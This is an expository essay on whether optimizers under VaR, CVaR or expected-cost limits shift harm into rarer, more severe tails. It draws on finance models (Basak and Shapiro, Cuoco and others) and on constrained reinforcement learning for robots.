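# Do optimizers constrained by risk metrics push harm into unmeasured tails?

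## Harm distributions, risk limits and the claim to be tested

A risk limit caps some statistic of the harm a decision-maker may cause or suffer. Banks apply such limits to the losses of their trading desks, and engineers apply them to robots and software agents that learn by trial and error. The statistic may be an average, a probability, or an average over the worst cases. The choice of statistic matters because the decision-maker is usually trying to maximize something else, such as profit or a task score.

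The worry about such limits comes from finance. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who must keep the probability of a large loss below a fixed level. When a large loss occurs, this investor loses more than they would have without the limit. A similar problem could arise for a learning agent whose safety rule is "harm may exceed 25 in at most 5% of episodes", because an episode with harm 26 and one with harm 26,000 count equally toward the 5%.

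Rules of this form are in use today. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) built a training method that accepts a cap on the probability of a collision during an episode, and ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They point out that many robotics requirements naturally take this form, and that capping a probability is not equivalent to capping average cost.

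### Policies, episodes and harm

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each step, picks an action and receives a reward. The surroundings then move to a new state, partly by chance. The agent picks actions using a policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. In practice, a neural network usually computes this distribution. One run from start to finish is an episode. The standard mathematical model of this loop is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

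A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost signal, separate from the reward, and a limit on that cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the harm of one episode as the sum of its step costs:

C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … (up to the last step of the episode)

The starting state, the agent's choices and the environment all involve chance, so C is a random variable, and the same policy produces different harm in different episodes. Each policy therefore has a distribution of harm, and setting a limit requires reducing that distribution to a single number.

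### Mean, Value-at-Risk and CVaR

The usual risk limit is an expected-cost limit, which requires the mean cost E[C] to satisfy E[C] ≤ d for some budget d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this does not guarantee that any particular episode stays within d. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also object that the mean does not distinguish infrequent severe events from frequent mild ones.

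Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a quantile. Choose a tail mass α, say 0.05 for the worst 5% of episodes. VaR is the smallest level that harm exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ α }

Finance usually quotes the complement, 1 − α, so a "95% VaR" has α = 0.05. A quantile limit requires VaR(C) ≤ ℓ for some harm line ℓ. Tangri and Calliess (2026) state in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that this holds exactly when P(C > ℓ) ≤ α, which engineers call a chance constraint.

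VaR is the smallest loss in the tail, though people often describe it as a worst case. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* suggests reading a daily VaR with a 1% tail as "the minimum twice-a-year loss", which at least prompts readers to ask how large the loss could be on those two days.

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), which finance more often calls expected shortfall, answers that question with an average: it is the mean harm over the worst α share of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that one can compute it as a minimum, without finding VaR beforehand:

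CVaR(C) = min over z of { z + E[(C − z)⁺] / α }

Here (C − z)⁺ is the amount by which harm exceeds z, or zero if it does not. When z rises by one unit, the first term of the formula rises by 1 and the second falls by about P(C > z)/α. Raising z therefore lowers the total as long as harm exceeds z with probability greater than α, and stops lowering it once that probability has fallen to α, which happens at VaR. So VaR is a minimizing z, and the minimum value is VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the worst α share of outcomes.

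Their proof assumed a continuous distribution. Harm in a safety problem often isn't continuous, because either nothing happens or something bad does, and "the average beyond VaR" then becomes ambiguous. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) resolved this ambiguity by splitting the probability mass at VaR and counting only as much of it as is needed to bring the tail's probability up to α. The minimization formula still holds unchanged.

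CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on VaR, but a policy that meets the VaR limit can still exceed the CVaR limit. CVaR also satisfies the coherence axioms, a set of consistency requirements for risk measures, while VaR in general does not.

### Objectives, constraints and the price of a violation

An agent maximizes its objective without limit, but its policy only has to satisfy a constraint, and satisfying it by a wide margin brings no extra reward. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because the right penalty can't be determined from a desired level of safety before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large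 may prevent the agent from learning the task. With a constraint, the designer specifies the acceptable level of harm directly.

Training algorithms often turn the constraint back into a penalty, but one that adjusts itself. With R for the total reward of an episode, they work on the expression

L = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a price per unit of violation. While estimated mean cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ and harm becomes more expensive to the agent. When mean cost is below d, λ falls, possibly to zero. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put CVaR or the probability of crossing the line in the place of E[C], and the multiplier then prices that instead.

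The multiplier λ responds to a single number, the constraint violation. Tetteh and Fleming note that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, and so the same adjustment of λ, however different their distributions. Under a quantile limit, the violation is P(C > ℓ) − α, which does not depend on how far C exceeds ℓ.

### Three policies under three limits

The table compares three invented policies, with α = 5% and a harm line of 25. Each policy causes no harm in the episodes that the table leaves out.

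| Policy | Harm when it occurs | How often | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10% | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 500 | 4% | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| C | 15,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0 | 30 |

Policy A breaks the quantile limit because its harm exceeds 25 in 10% of episodes. B and C satisfy the limit. Both are harmless in more than 95% of episodes, so their VaR is zero, the same as for a policy that never does any harm. An optimizer that moved from A to B would meet the limit but multiply its mean harm by almost seven.

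All three satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25. B uses most of the budget and the other two hardly touch it.

Calculating CVaR for B requires the splitting rule. The worst 5% of its episodes are the 4% with a harm of 500 plus another 1% with no harm, so the average is (0.04 × 500 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 400. Averaging only the harm strictly above VaR would have given 500, and averaging everything at or above VaR would have given 20. A CVaR limit of at least 30 but below 400 excludes B and allows A and C. A limit of 25 excludes all three.

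No CVaR limit at this α can separate A from C. When a policy does harm in fewer than 5% of its episodes and none in the rest, its CVaR is its mean harm divided by 0.05, so halving the frequency of harm and doubling its severity leaves CVaR unchanged. C's harm of 15,000 therefore gives a CVaR of only 30. Lowering α to 0.01% separates the two policies (CVaR is 30 for A and 15,000 for C), but the statistic then depends on one episode in ten thousand.

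### The claim as four premises

The claim is that an agent optimized under a limit ends up with rarer but more severe failures. It needs four things to be true together:

1. The limit does not depend on how severe harm is in some region of the distribution.
2. The optimizer gains by letting harm in that region grow.
3. The optimizer has actions available that move harm there.
4. Nothing else in its objective or its constraints counts that harm.

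For a quantile limit, premise 1 follows from the definition. If B's 500 were 5 million, its VaR would still be zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev regarded this as a very serious shortcoming, because VaR cannot distinguish losses slightly above the threshold from overwhelming ones. An expected-cost limit does account for severity, but weights it by probability. If the limit is 25 and there is no other harm, an event that occurs in 4% of episodes can cause harm of up to 625, and one that occurs in 0.01% of episodes can cause harm of up to 250,000.

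Premises 2 and 3 concern the optimizer and its surroundings, and no definition can establish them. *VAR versus expected shortfall*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, gives the example of a trader whose bank caps the portfolio's one-day VaR at $10 million with a 1% tail. The trader could build a position that loses less than $10 million on 99% of days and $500 million on the remaining 1%. Financial markets offer such positions and pay traders to take them, so the trader has both the means and the incentive. A delivery robot may have no manoeuvre that exchanges frequent small bumps for an occasional serious crash, or the manoeuvre may save no time. The optimizer does not have to intend such an exchange, because a training algorithm that follows reward will find it if exploration happens to reach it.

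The same article adds that most traders would not behave this way, though some might. Presumably most of them have other things to lose, so premise 4 does not hold for them. It can also fail when a second limit, or a reward that stops when the robot breaks, counts the harm that the quantile limit misses. As worded, though, premise 4 is stronger than the claim requires. The claim requires only that nothing else counts the harm *heavily enough* to cancel the gain. Basak and Shapiro's investor dislikes every loss, and each further loss more than the last, so severe harm does enter the objective, but the losses in the worst states still grow.

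### Three ways for a tail to go unmeasured

Severe harm can escape a limit for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

The harm may lie beyond the quantile, as Policy B's 500 does. The cost signal records it and any decent test will find it, but its size does not affect whether the policy meets the VaR limit. Replacing VaR with CVaR corrects this.

The harm may be missing from the samples, because E[C] and CVaR have to be estimated from a finite number of episodes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the scarcity of tail observations. A 100-episode test of policy C has about a 99% chance of recording only zeros, which would make every statistic in the table zero.

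The cost signal may also leave the harm out. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks for testing constrained agents. In one family of tasks, the scene includes a vase that represents a fragile object, but the agent is not penalized for hitting it. Broken vases therefore have no effect on C, and no statistic of C can reflect them. Coarse scoring can also hide harm. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 if not, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The total cost of an episode cannot exceed 1,000, so policy C's 15,000 could never appear.

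### A tail left alone and a tail made worse

Tail shifting occurs when a risk limit increases severe harm compared with having no limit. Merely failing to reduce severe harm is not tail shifting, but the two are easy to confuse because the resulting policies can look much alike.

Suppose an agent with no limit incurs a cost of 30 in 6% of episodes and 500 in another 4%, giving a CVaR of 406. Under the quantile limit, the agent might eliminate the cost in the 6% and change nothing else, which gives policy B, with a CVaR of 400. It might also make up for the lost reward by taking larger risks in the remaining 4%, raising the cost of those episodes to 600. Its CVaR is then 480 and its mean cost is 24. Both policies satisfy the quantile limit and an expected-cost limit of 25. Because both also cause severe harm in 4% of episodes, inspecting the finished policy alone doesn't show whether the limit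 made that harm worse. That requires knowing what the same optimizer does without the limit.

Much of the evidence on trained agents lacks that comparison. On one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming found that agents trained under an expected-cost limit of 25 had a mean cost of only 8, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. This shows that agents can meet the limit and still have a bad tail, but it doesn't by itself show whether the limit contributed to that tail.

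The comparison also means that premise 2 must be read more strictly. If severe harm is beneficial to the optimizer regardless of the limit, an unlimited optimizer will already have accepted the optimal amount of it, and the limit merely leaves it there. The tail grows only if the limit itself creates the gain from severe harm. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the limit creates this gain through the budget. Protecting wealth in moderately bad states costs money, and the investor funds this by accepting less wealth in the good states and in the very worst ones.

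## Why a quantile limit can make the worst outcomes worse

The budget effect can also occur outside financial markets. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot faces three hazards, at most one of which occurs in any episode, and its operator has 6 units to spend on prevention.

| Hazard | Probability | Harm | Cost to prevent | Cost per percentage point of probability | Cost per unit of expected harm |
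|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape | 6% | 30 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Collision | 3% | 100 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| Battery fire | 1% | 1,000 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |

An operator who wants the lowest expected harm spends the whole budget on preventing the fire, which removes 10 units of expected harm. Preventing both the scrape and the collision would use the same budget but remove only 4.8 units. With the fire prevented, harm still occurs in 9% of episodes, and expected harm is 4.8.

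A new rule now allows harm to exceed 20 with probability at most 4%. Every hazard in the table exceeds 20, so a 9% chance of harm breaks the rule. The operator can comply only by preventing the scrape, which takes 2 units. The remaining 4 units are not enough to prevent the fire, so the operator uses them to prevent the collision. The chance of harm falls to 1%, well below the 4% limit. But expected harm rises to 10, and the average over the worst 4% of episodes rises from 82.5 to 250.

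The operator still wants to minimize expected harm and still counts the fire at its full severity. But the rule requires the operator to spend first on reducing probability, and preventing the fire is the worst purchase on the list by that measure, even though it is the best by expected harm.

The reversal depends on the numbers in the example. With a budget of 8, the operator would prevent the scrape and the fire with or without the rule, and the remaining 3% chance of a collision would be within the limit. The same happens if preventing the fire costs 4 instead of 6. So the tail gets worse here because the budget is tight and because the most severe hazard costs the most to prevent per percentage point of probability. The second condition need not hold for an arbitrary list of hazards, but in financial markets there is a systematic reason for it to hold, and Basak and Shapiro's result depends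 on that reason.

### States and their prices

Basak and Shapiro study an investor who starts with wealth W(0), trades a riskless bond and several stocks until a fixed date T, and maximizes the expected utility of final wealth, E[u(W(T))]. Utility rises with wealth at a declining rate, and the value of an extra unit grows without bound as wealth approaches zero. This investor would therefore give up a great deal to avoid ruin. The limit is

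P(W(T) ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

where F is a floor on final wealth. If harm is the loss C = W(0) − W(T), this is the quantile limit P(C > ℓ) ≤ α with ℓ = W(0) − F. Setting α to 1 gives an investor with no limit, for comparison. Setting α to 0 gives what finance calls a portfolio insurer, who must finish at or above the floor whatever happens.

A state is one complete course that the market might take up to date T. Basak and Shapiro assume a complete market, in which the investor can produce any pattern of final wealth across states by trading, as long as the pattern costs no more than W(0) today. Each state has a price ξ, which is today's cost of one unit of wealth in that state divided by the state's probability. With ξ scaled to equal 1 at the start, the budget is

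E[ξ W(T)] ≤ W(0)

A contract that pays out in a crash costs more than one that pays out equally often in a boom, because in a crash most people have less and value an extra unit more. Likewise, in a version of Basak and Shapiro's model where supply and demand determine prices, ξ falls as the economy's output rises. So a given amount of protection costs the most per percentage point of probability in the most harmful states, as it did with the battery fire.

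Trading can produce any pattern of wealth across states that the investor can afford. The investor's problem therefore reduces to choosing an amount of wealth for each state, subject to one budget and one limit, without following a portfolio from day to day.

### Which losses the investor insures

Without a limit, the investor buys wealth in each state until its marginal utility equals yξ, where y is the utility that one more unit of initial wealth would bring. Final wealth is then I(yξ), where I is the inverse of the marginal utility function, so the investor ends up with less wealth in states where it is more expensive.

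Proposition 1 gives the solution when the limit binds:

W(T) = I(yξ) if ξ < ξ₁ (good states)

W(T) = F if ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂ (intermediate states)

W(T) = I(yξ) if ξ ≥ ξ₂ (bad states)

The lower threshold ξ₁ is the price at which freely chosen wealth falls to the floor. The price exceeds the upper threshold ξ₂ with probability exactly α. Between the two thresholds, the investor buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. Above ξ₂, the investor buys no protection and uses the whole allowance for losses there.

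In Basak and Shapiro's main numerical example, utility is logarithmic, initial wealth is 1, the floor is 0.9, α is 1% and the horizon is one year. The thresholds are ξ₁ = 0.99 and ξ₂ = 2.23, so good states have a probability of about 62%, intermediate states 37% and bad states 1%. For the same parameters, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, calculate a multiplier of 1 without a limit, 1.12 with the VaR limit and 1.15 for a portfolio insurer.

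These multipliers show how the investor pays for protection. Under logarithmic utility, I(yξ) is 1/(yξ), so raising y from 1 to 1.12 cuts wealth to 89% of its former level in every good and bad state. The investor spends the other 11% on reaching the floor in the intermediate states. A portfolio insurer, who must also cover the bad states, keeps 87% in the good ones. Leaving the worst 1% uncovered therefore saves only about two percentage points of good-state wealth, but the investor has no reason to forgo this saving.

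Basak and Shapiro also describe the VaR-limited investor's plan in terms of options. The investor holds the portfolio insurer's plan and sells contracts that require the investor to pay only in the bad states. The income from those contracts helps pay for the insurance in all other states.

The boundary ξ₂ depends only on α and the distribution of state prices, not on the investor's wealth or attitude to risk. Investors in the same market with the same α will therefore leave the same states uninsured, so their largest losses will occur together.

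### The argument state by state

Basak and Shapiro prove the result by treating each state as a separate choice. In a state with price ξ, let the investor pick W to maximize

u(W) − yξW + y₂ · 1{W ≥ F}

The first two terms are the utility of wealth minus its cost. The last is a bonus, equal to y₂ if wealth reaches the floor F and zero otherwise. The best choice is either I(yξ), the amount the investor would buy without the bonus, or exactly F, the cheapest amount that earns the bonus.

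In a good state, I(yξ) is already above F and the bonus is free. In any other state, the investor has to give up

G(ξ) = [u(I(yξ)) − yξ I(yξ)] − [u(F) − yξF]

to obtain it. As ξ rises, G rises at the rate y(F − I(yξ)). This rate is positive whenever freely chosen wealth is below the floor, and it increases as that wealth falls further. Worse states thus cost more to insure for two reasons: each unit of wealth has a higher price, and the investor is short of more units.

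The bonus, however, is y₂ in every state. The investor accepts it in states up to ξ₂, where G(ξ) reaches y₂, and declines it in all more expensive states. The value of y₂ is set so that the states where the investor declines have a total probability of exactly α.

This flat bonus expresses premise 1 mathematically. An investor who misses the floor gains nothing from the limit by getting closer to it, so wealth drops back to I(yξ). Protecting the intermediate states has tightened the budget, which makes y higher and I(yξ) lower than they would be without the limit.

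To complete the proof, we compare the plan in Proposition 1 with any other plan that respects the budget and the limit. In each state, the expression above is no higher for the alternative. The Proposition 1 plan also spends the whole budget and uses exactly the permitted probability of loss, so differences in the budget and bonus terms, averaged over states, cannot give the alternative higher expected utility.

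The model satisfies the first three premises and the weaker form of the fourth. Premise 3 holds because a complete market lets the investor arrange larger losses above ξ₂.

### How much worse the tail becomes

At ξ₂, final wealth jumps down from the floor to a much lower level, K = I(yξ₂). No outcome lies between the two. In the numerical example K is about 0.40, so the investor never finishes with a loss between 10% and 60% of initial wealth. The distribution has a spike at a loss of exactly 10%, then an empty stretch, then a tail with total probability α. (An evaluator could look for such a gap in an agent's harm.)

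The next table compares three investors in this example. The figures follow from Proposition 1, assuming an interest rate of 5% and a market price of risk (the extra return that stocks offer per unit of volatility) of 0.4.

| | No limit | VaR limit, α = 1% | Portfolio insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above 10% | 28% | 1% | 0 |
| Average shortfall below the floor, over all outcomes | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0 |
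| Chance of a loss above 60% | 0.4% | 1% | 0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% (CVaR) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The limit makes losses above 10% rare and cuts the average shortfall below the floor by about nine tenths, which is most of what a regulator would want from it. But it also causes tail shifting, making a loss above 60% more than twice as likely and raising CVaR by about 7%.

Proposition 2 shows that the numerical example is not a special case. It covers investors with constant relative risk aversion (whose attitude to a given percentage loss is the same at any level of wealth), a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk. Basak and Shapiro measure large losses by

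L = E[(K − W(T)) · 1{W(T) ≤ K}]

which is the average amount by which wealth falls below K, counting zero whenever it does not. They prove that L is at least as large with the VaR limit as without it, and that the same holds when state prices weight the losses. The proposition is needed because comparing the two investors state by state leaves out part of the picture. They fall below K in different sets of states, and the VaR-limited investor does so in more of them.

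The apparent size of the increase depends on which part of a loss is counted. In the example above, L more than doubles, though from a tiny base, because it includes only the part of a loss beyond 60%. Basak and Shapiro instead count the whole shortfall below the floor in the bad states. They vary α from 1% to 5%, the horizon from three months to a year, and relative risk aversion from 0.5 to 2. Across these cases, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit.

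The 101% to 110% range is easy to miss because it appears in a note under a table of much larger ratios. In many of the table's entries, losses under the VaR limit are two to ten times those of an investor under a limit on expected losses. Those ratios show how much more the other limit could achieve, so the range in the note is the relevant measure of the damage the VaR limit does.

The effect is this modest because the investor funds the protection by cutting wealth by the same proportion in every uninsured state, and good states outnumber bad ones by about 62 to 1 in the example. Most of the money therefore comes from good outcomes. The robot's operator had no good outcomes to draw on and had to choose between whole hazards, so all the added harm from meeting the limit came from the fire.

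### Larger bets when the outcome is in doubt

Proposition 1 describes where the investor ends up. Proposition 3 describes the trading that leads there. Let q be the fraction of wealth in stocks divided by the fraction that an investor without a limit would hold. With time τ left before the horizon,

q = 1 − A/W(t) + γ(F − K) e^(−rτ) φ(d) / (W(t) κ √τ)

Here A is the current value of receiving F in the intermediate states, γ is relative risk aversion, r is the interest rate, and κ is the market price of risk. φ is the normal density, and d is a standardized distance between the current state price and the boundary ξ₂.

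The term with A lowers q, because the investor holds bonds to guarantee the floor. The last term raises q in proportion to the gap F − K. This term is largest when the market is close to the boundary, and there it grows as the horizon approaches. Near the boundary shortly before the horizon, a small movement in stock prices determines whether the investor should finish with 0.9 or 0.4, and the investor needs a very large position in stocks to produce that jump in wealth.

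So the investor holds fewer stocks than usual when a mild loss threatens, and more than usual when a severe one does. If the market falls so far that the floor is unreachable, the holding returns to its usual level (q = 1). Halfway through the year in the numerical example, the formula gives a peak of about 1.75 times the usual holding, and q exceeds 1 in fewer than one case in a hundred.

### Limits that traders face every day

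Basak and Shapiro apply their limit to wealth on a single date, whereas a bank normally recalculates the VaR of its trading positions every day. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) modelled this kind of re-evaluation in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* and reached a much more favourable conclusion. In the working-paper version, they call the earlier conclusions incorrect under this common practice. They report that a trader under the limit always takes less risk than one without it, and that extreme losses are also less likely.

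The result comes from how the risk manager calculates VaR. The manager doesn't know what the trader will do next, so the calculation takes the present portfolio as fixed over a short window. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, work through a close variant with one stock. If the trader has an amount Π in a stock with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the interest rate is zero, the loss over a window of length Δ has a normal distribution, and the limit becomes

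VaR = Π (zσ√Δ − μΔ) ≤ R

where z is about 2.33 for a 1% tail. The trader controls nothing inside the brackets, so the VaR limit simply caps the size of the position. Take an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 25% and a window of 30 trading days. A VaR limit of 0.1 then allows a stock position of at most about 0.55.

A CVaR limit has the same form, with 2.67 in place of 2.33. In this example, a CVaR limit of 0.116 allows exactly the same positions as a VaR limit of 0.1. Cuoco and his co-authors prove a similar equivalence in their own model, where the manager takes the share of wealth in each asset as fixed instead of the amount. In that model, a limit on the tail average can always be converted into a VaR limit, and vice versa.

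With re-evaluation, premise 3 no longer holds, because the trader cannot enlarge the tail without also enlarging the quantile. The trader also cannot build the plan in Proposition 1 gradually. If the market were near the boundary shortly before the horizon, that plan would require a huge stock position, which is above the cap.

This conclusion assumes that losses over the window have a distribution whose tail grows in step with its quantile, and that the trader can hold only stocks and bonds. An option can produce a small gain on most days and an enormous loss on a few, even if the trader makes no further trades. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader who cares little about extreme losses could hold a series of such options, replacing each as it expires, and satisfy even a re-evaluated CVaR limit throughout. Premise 3 holds again when options are available.

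The same distinction applies to learning agents. A cap on P(C > ℓ) for a whole episode resembles Basak and Shapiro's limit, because the agent can adjust its risks during the episode and the cap applies only to the total. A cap on the risk of each action, calculated from the current state, is closer to Cuoco's. But a per-action cap would help only if actions with a worse tail also had a noticeably worse quantile, which need not hold for robots or software in general.

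### Repeated limits with free trading between them

Basak and Shapiro state that when the VaR limit applies repeatedly, the optimal plan keeps its structure and many of their results still hold. This seems to conflict with Cuoco's finding, but the limits in the two models are based on different assumptions about trading between checks. In *Economic Costs and Benefits of Imposing Short-Horizon Value-at-Risk Type Regulation*, Shi and Werker (2011) drop the fixed-portfolio assumption and let the investor trade freely until the next check.

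Shi and Werker's main example is a pension fund. Dutch rules require such funds to keep the probability of underfunding one year ahead below 2.5%, although typical pension liabilities last 15 years or more. Their model divides the investment period into equal parts, with a VaR check at the end of each. At every check except the last, the fund must also have enough wealth to meet the next limit. It therefore cannot leave the bad states completely unprotected. Even in those states, its wealth must cover the cost of reaching the floor in all but the worst α share of later outcomes.

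With this requirement, more frequent checks reduce both the probability and the size of losses. In an example with a 15-year horizon, a floor of 1.05 and initial wealth of 1.1, the expected shortfall below the floor is about 0.35% without a limit and almost zero with 15 yearly limits. But with 15 limits the fund loses much of its ability to profit from rising markets. Shi and Werker put this cost at 4.3% in equivalent wealth, compared with 0.05% for two limits, and conclude that the 15 limits cost more than they are worth in this example.

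The repeated limits work through premise 4. A deep loss today would make it impossible to meet tomorrow's limit, so the fund must now take account of severity, which today's limit does not measure. This protection weakens towards the end because no check follows the last one. The final period is the single-limit problem again, with its worst states uninsured. The protection also depends on the assumption that the fund will never let its wealth fall below the required minimum. A fund that expected to close, or to be rescued, might not treat the next limit as binding.

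The fund also still makes some bets, increasing its risky holdings when the market has deteriorated but the outcome is still uncertain, as Basak and Shapiro's investor does. Unlike an investor under a single limit, it buys more riskless bonds at the same time, so that it can still comply at the next check if the bet fails.

### Sudden price jumps

Prices in all these models move continuously, so a crash consists of many small declines. Zhang and colleagues add sudden downward jumps. They let the investor trade an option as well as the stock, which keeps the market complete and lets the investor choose how much jump risk to bear.

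Investors demand extra compensation for bearing crash risk, so market prices imply that crashes happen more often than they really do. If the implied frequency is twice the real one, the bad states become much more expensive, and the boundary ξ₂ rises from 2.23 to 5.98. Zhang and colleagues find that before the horizon the investor then behaves more like a portfolio insurer, and has more wealth than an investor without a limit in a larger share of the bad states. They conclude that jump risk lessens the problem Basak and Shapiro found.

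Their figures suggest that adding jumps does little to final losses. All four premises still hold, the solution has the same three regions, and the investor still leaves the worst 1% uninsured. The multiplier rises from 1.12 to 1.34, so final wealth in those states falls from 89% to 75% of what an investor without a limit would have. But at the edge of the uninsured region, the limit adds a similar loss in both cases, 4.2% of initial wealth with jumps and 4.8% without, because jumps leave investors with so little there, whether or not they have a limit.

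Jumps also affect whether the investor complies with the limit. An investor who ignores them and uses 2.23 as the boundary will breach the limit, because the states beyond it have a total probability above α. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why many institutions failed to meet their VaR limits in the financial crisis. This error in estimating probabilities could occur even if nobody had an incentive to enlarge the tail.

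### Investors who spend along the way

Basak and Shapiro's basic investor cares only about wealth at the horizon. In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002) consider investors who also value consumption before then. Only some of these investors face a VaR limit, and stock prices adjust until the market clears.

They find that the limit usually lowers stock market volatility and makes severe market losses less likely. The opposite can happen when investors consume a large share of their wealth or when α is high. VaR-limited investors then take large bets in very bad states, and their demand for stocks makes the market riskier.

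A thinner tail of market returns is good for everyone who owns stocks, but tail shifting concerns the losses of the investor under the limit, so this evidence bears on it only indirectly. That investor's optimal plan again has three regions, and in the bad states the investor does not try to reach the floor. Allowing consumption before the horizon therefore removes none of the four premises, though it does show that larger losses for an individual need not make the market more dangerous.

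Berkelaar and colleagues also question whether the betting is as strange as it looks. Psychologists have observed that many people strongly avoid small losses but take risks once they are behind, hoping to recover what they lost. An investor with these preferences would follow a similar strategy even without a VaR limit, so imposing one would change their behaviour less than it changes that of Basak and Shapiro's steadily risk-averse investor.

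### Insurers that shareholders control

One exception comes from life insurance. *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018) examines policies that promise customers a guaranteed sum plus a share of any surplus. If the insurer's assets fall short of the guarantee, customers receive whatever remains and shareholders receive nothing. Managers choose investments to benefit the shareholders.

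Without regulation, such an insurer's optimal plan leaves no assets in the states where it misses the guarantee. Any assets there would go to customers, and funding them would reduce what shareholders receive in better states. A VaR limit requires the insurer to meet the guarantee in more states. Customers already received nothing in the states that remain uncovered, so the cost of compliance cannot reduce their payment there.

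The limit makes the insurer invest more prudently and raises the customers' expected utility. A stricter limit helps the customers more but also hurts the shareholders more. If the insurer instead maximized the utility of its total assets, without separating shareholders from customers, a VaR limit could make its worst losses larger, as it can for Basak and Shapiro's investor.

Premise 2 does not strictly hold in the insurer's case, because shareholders gain just as much from severe losses to customers without the limit as with it. An AI agent whose reward ignored severe harm entirely would be in a similar position. A quantile limit might fail to restrain this agent, but it would have less room to worsen the agent's behavior than that of an agent that had been giving up some reward to keep severe harm down.

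The exception does not extend to every optimizer with this kind of objective. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) gives a numerical example in which the portfolio without a VaR limit ends at zero with a probability below 0.06%, less than the α that the limit allows. Adding the limit makes the portfolio riskier, with much higher volatility in the worst states. The portfolio almost never ended at zero without the limit, so its worst outcomes could still get worse.

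## What the coherence axioms require and what they leave open

The investors and insurers in these models each have one portfolio and one limit. A bank has many trading desks, and a company may run many software agents, so we also need to know how separate limits on the parts constrain the risk of the whole. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent.

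Write ρ(C) for the number that a risk measure assigns to a random harm C. For any harms C and D, any fixed amount a and any scale factor k > 0, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if C ≤ D in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(D)
- Translation invariance: ρ(C + a) = ρ(C) + a
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kC) = kρ(C)
- Subadditivity: ρ(C + D) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(D)

### Reasons and objections

Some familiar statistics violate monotonicity, although the axiom seems obvious. One example is the mean loss plus one standard deviation. A desk that never gains or loses anything scores 0. A desk that never loses and has a 1% chance of gaining 100 scores about 9, because the possible gain raises the standard deviation. The second desk does at least as well in every outcome and still gets the worse score. The main objection to monotonicity is that it is a weak requirement. It prevents ρ from falling as harm grows but allows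 it to stay the same, so VaR satisfies the axiom despite ignoring the severity of losses beyond the quantile.

Translation invariance means that if every outcome gets worse by 10, measured risk rises by 10. A regulator can then read ρ(C) as the capital a bank must hold, because holding that much cash against the losses reduces the measured risk to zero. This reading requires an asset whose value is certain, and an international bank may not have one, since dollars are risky to someone who counts in euros. Artzner, Delbaen and Koch-Medina (2009), in *Risk Measures and Efficient use of Capital*, let the bank hold a mix of several reference assets instead.

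The choice of currency can even decide whether a bank passes a risk test. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, cites a theorem that a position with a VaR of zero or less in one currency also has one in any other, while expected shortfall lacks this property. VaR has it because the test checks only whether losses are rare enough, not how large they are, and converting currencies never turns a gain into a loss. For a delivery robot, there is usually no cash to set against a collision, so the axiom does little more than fix the units.

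Under positive homogeneity, doubling a position doubles its risk. Subadditivity already prevents the risk from more than doubling. Homogeneity adds that it must at least double, because two copies of the same bet do not offset each other. The objection is that large harms may be disproportionately bad. A bank can sell a small holding in an afternoon, but selling one a hundred times as large may push down the price. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, consider this axiom the key fault of expected shortfall, since a position that adds no measured risk at one size adds none at any size.

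The subadditivity axiom makes it useful to set risk limits on parts of a firm. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank that sets capital branch by branch. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the regulator should be able to trust that the whole bank does too. In a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath complained that VaR does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities.

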